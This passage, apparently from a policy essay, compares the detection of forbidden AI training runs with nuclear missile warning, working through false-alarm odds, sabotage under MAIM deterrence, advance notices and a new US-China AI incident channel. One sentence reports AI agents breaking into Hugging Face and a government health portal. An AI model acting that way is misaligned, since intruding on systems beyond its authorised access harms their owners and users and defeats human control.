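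Whether a low probability justifies acting depends on the action. An audit does little harm, so a 0.9 percent chance could justify one. Sabotage does much more harm, but supporters of MAIM believe missing a real bid for dominance could be catastrophic. If a government thinks missing a real bid would be 99 times worse than attacking a harmless site, it should attack whenever the probability exceeds 1 percent. The probability after a software flag alone is almost that high, and if look-alikes are common, the software flags about 100 harmless sites a year.

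The example shows how a belief in very high stakes can justify acting on very weak evidence, although few governments would attack 100 data centers to stop one training run, and retaliation would soon make a mistake more damaging. Sabotage is more tempting than a launch on warning because it might stop the threat. But MIRI expects sabotage mostly to delay a project, since developers can resume from a saved copy of the model, and this makes sabotage less tempting.

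Making a rival's success less dangerous would also weaken the incentive to act on a doubtful warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its own AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Missile submarines have a similar effect in nuclear strategy, because a country that can survive the worst case has less reason to act before it is sure. It is unclear how well resilience would work if superintelligence could give an attacker the decisive advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

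### Where the comparison with missile warning fails

The most obvious difference is that an officer has minutes to judge a missile warning, while investigators of a training run may have days or weeks to question the operator, wait for another satellite pass or visit the building. But they could lose much of this time if AI began to improve itself quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after fully automated AI research, but they cite a critic who thinks the gap could be days to weeks.

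A rocket engine is also much harder to disguise than a training run. All rockets produce a hot exhaust, and a missile's path soon reveals roughly where it will land. Forbidden training differs from permitted training mainly in its size, and the operator can disguise it by splitting the work between sites or changing its timing. The sensors may also be on the rival's territory, in which case the operator knows where they are and can practice evading them.

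In October 1962, NORAD learned that the report of a missile from Cuba was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. No comparable event would show whether an alert about an undeclared training run was false. If the inspectors find nothing, the run may have ended or moved elsewhere. If a government sabotages the site, it may never learn whether the project was dangerous, and its officials will be tempted to count the attack as a success. Without reliable answers, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate or correct the assumptions in the calculation above.

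Monitoring AI has one advantage over missile warning. No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, but companies train models every day, so engineers could measure how many training runs a detector misses. They would need operators willing to let them install meters in working data centers. They could also ask some operators to try to hide their training runs, and repeat the test whenever the chips or training methods changed.

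### Which nuclear safeguards carry over

NORAD's separate test computer is the easiest safeguard to copy. Inspectors could test their software on machines with no connection to the live display, and should do so before the first real alert.

Independent confirmation is still valuable, but only if the second sensor provides evidence on the point in doubt. A power meter and an infrared camera can confirm that a site is busy, but neither can show that its work is illegal. The sensors should also not depend on the same program.

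Advance notice would probably help the most, because legal training runs would be a large source of false alarms. An operator could announce the start, expected power use and length of each large run. If look-alikes are common and notices explained nine out of ten harmless flags, the chance that an unexplained flag is a banned run would rise from 0.9 percent to about 8 percent. The notices would have to reach the analyst watching the display, which the Norwegian notice of 1994 seems not to have done. A dishonest operator could announce a small run as cover for a large one, so inspectors would still need to check some announced runs.

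The first steps should be reversible, as starting bomber engines was. A government can ask for an explanation, request an inspection or propose a temporary limit on the site's power. It can also ask the operator to save the model and pause the run, which delays an honest operator and costs it some money but does not destroy the work.

Covert sabotage, the lowest step on the MAIM ladder, fails this test. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival can learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line. But after a false alarm, the rival would know it had crossed no line and would see only an attack. It might then hide its next data center, which would make its innocent work look more suspicious.

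### The US-China incident channel

A government that receives an alert about a rival's AI project also needs someone on the other side to ask about it. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China confirmed this the next day but called it a channel for "AI incidents." The two countries also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

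Neither announcement defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The investor also asked who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be a break-in to computers in the other country by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to do it.

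A channel like this would help most when one country's AI had accidentally caused trouble and its government wanted to show that it had not ordered an attack. An alert about a data center requires a different kind of message, because the worried government has to ask a question and the other has to reveal something about its own work. The American and Soviet codes of 1976 provided for both kinds of message. The United States and China have no agreement limiting training runs, and a rise in power use that broke no rule might not count as an incident.

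In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have this habit because they exchange routine notices. Announcements of large AI training runs could build the same habit if both governments were willing to disclose the runs.

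Progress since September has been slow. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A separate group on crisis communication between the two militaries had met in Washington a week earlier, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

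Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, which said only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of late November, neither government had publicly said that the incident channel was working.
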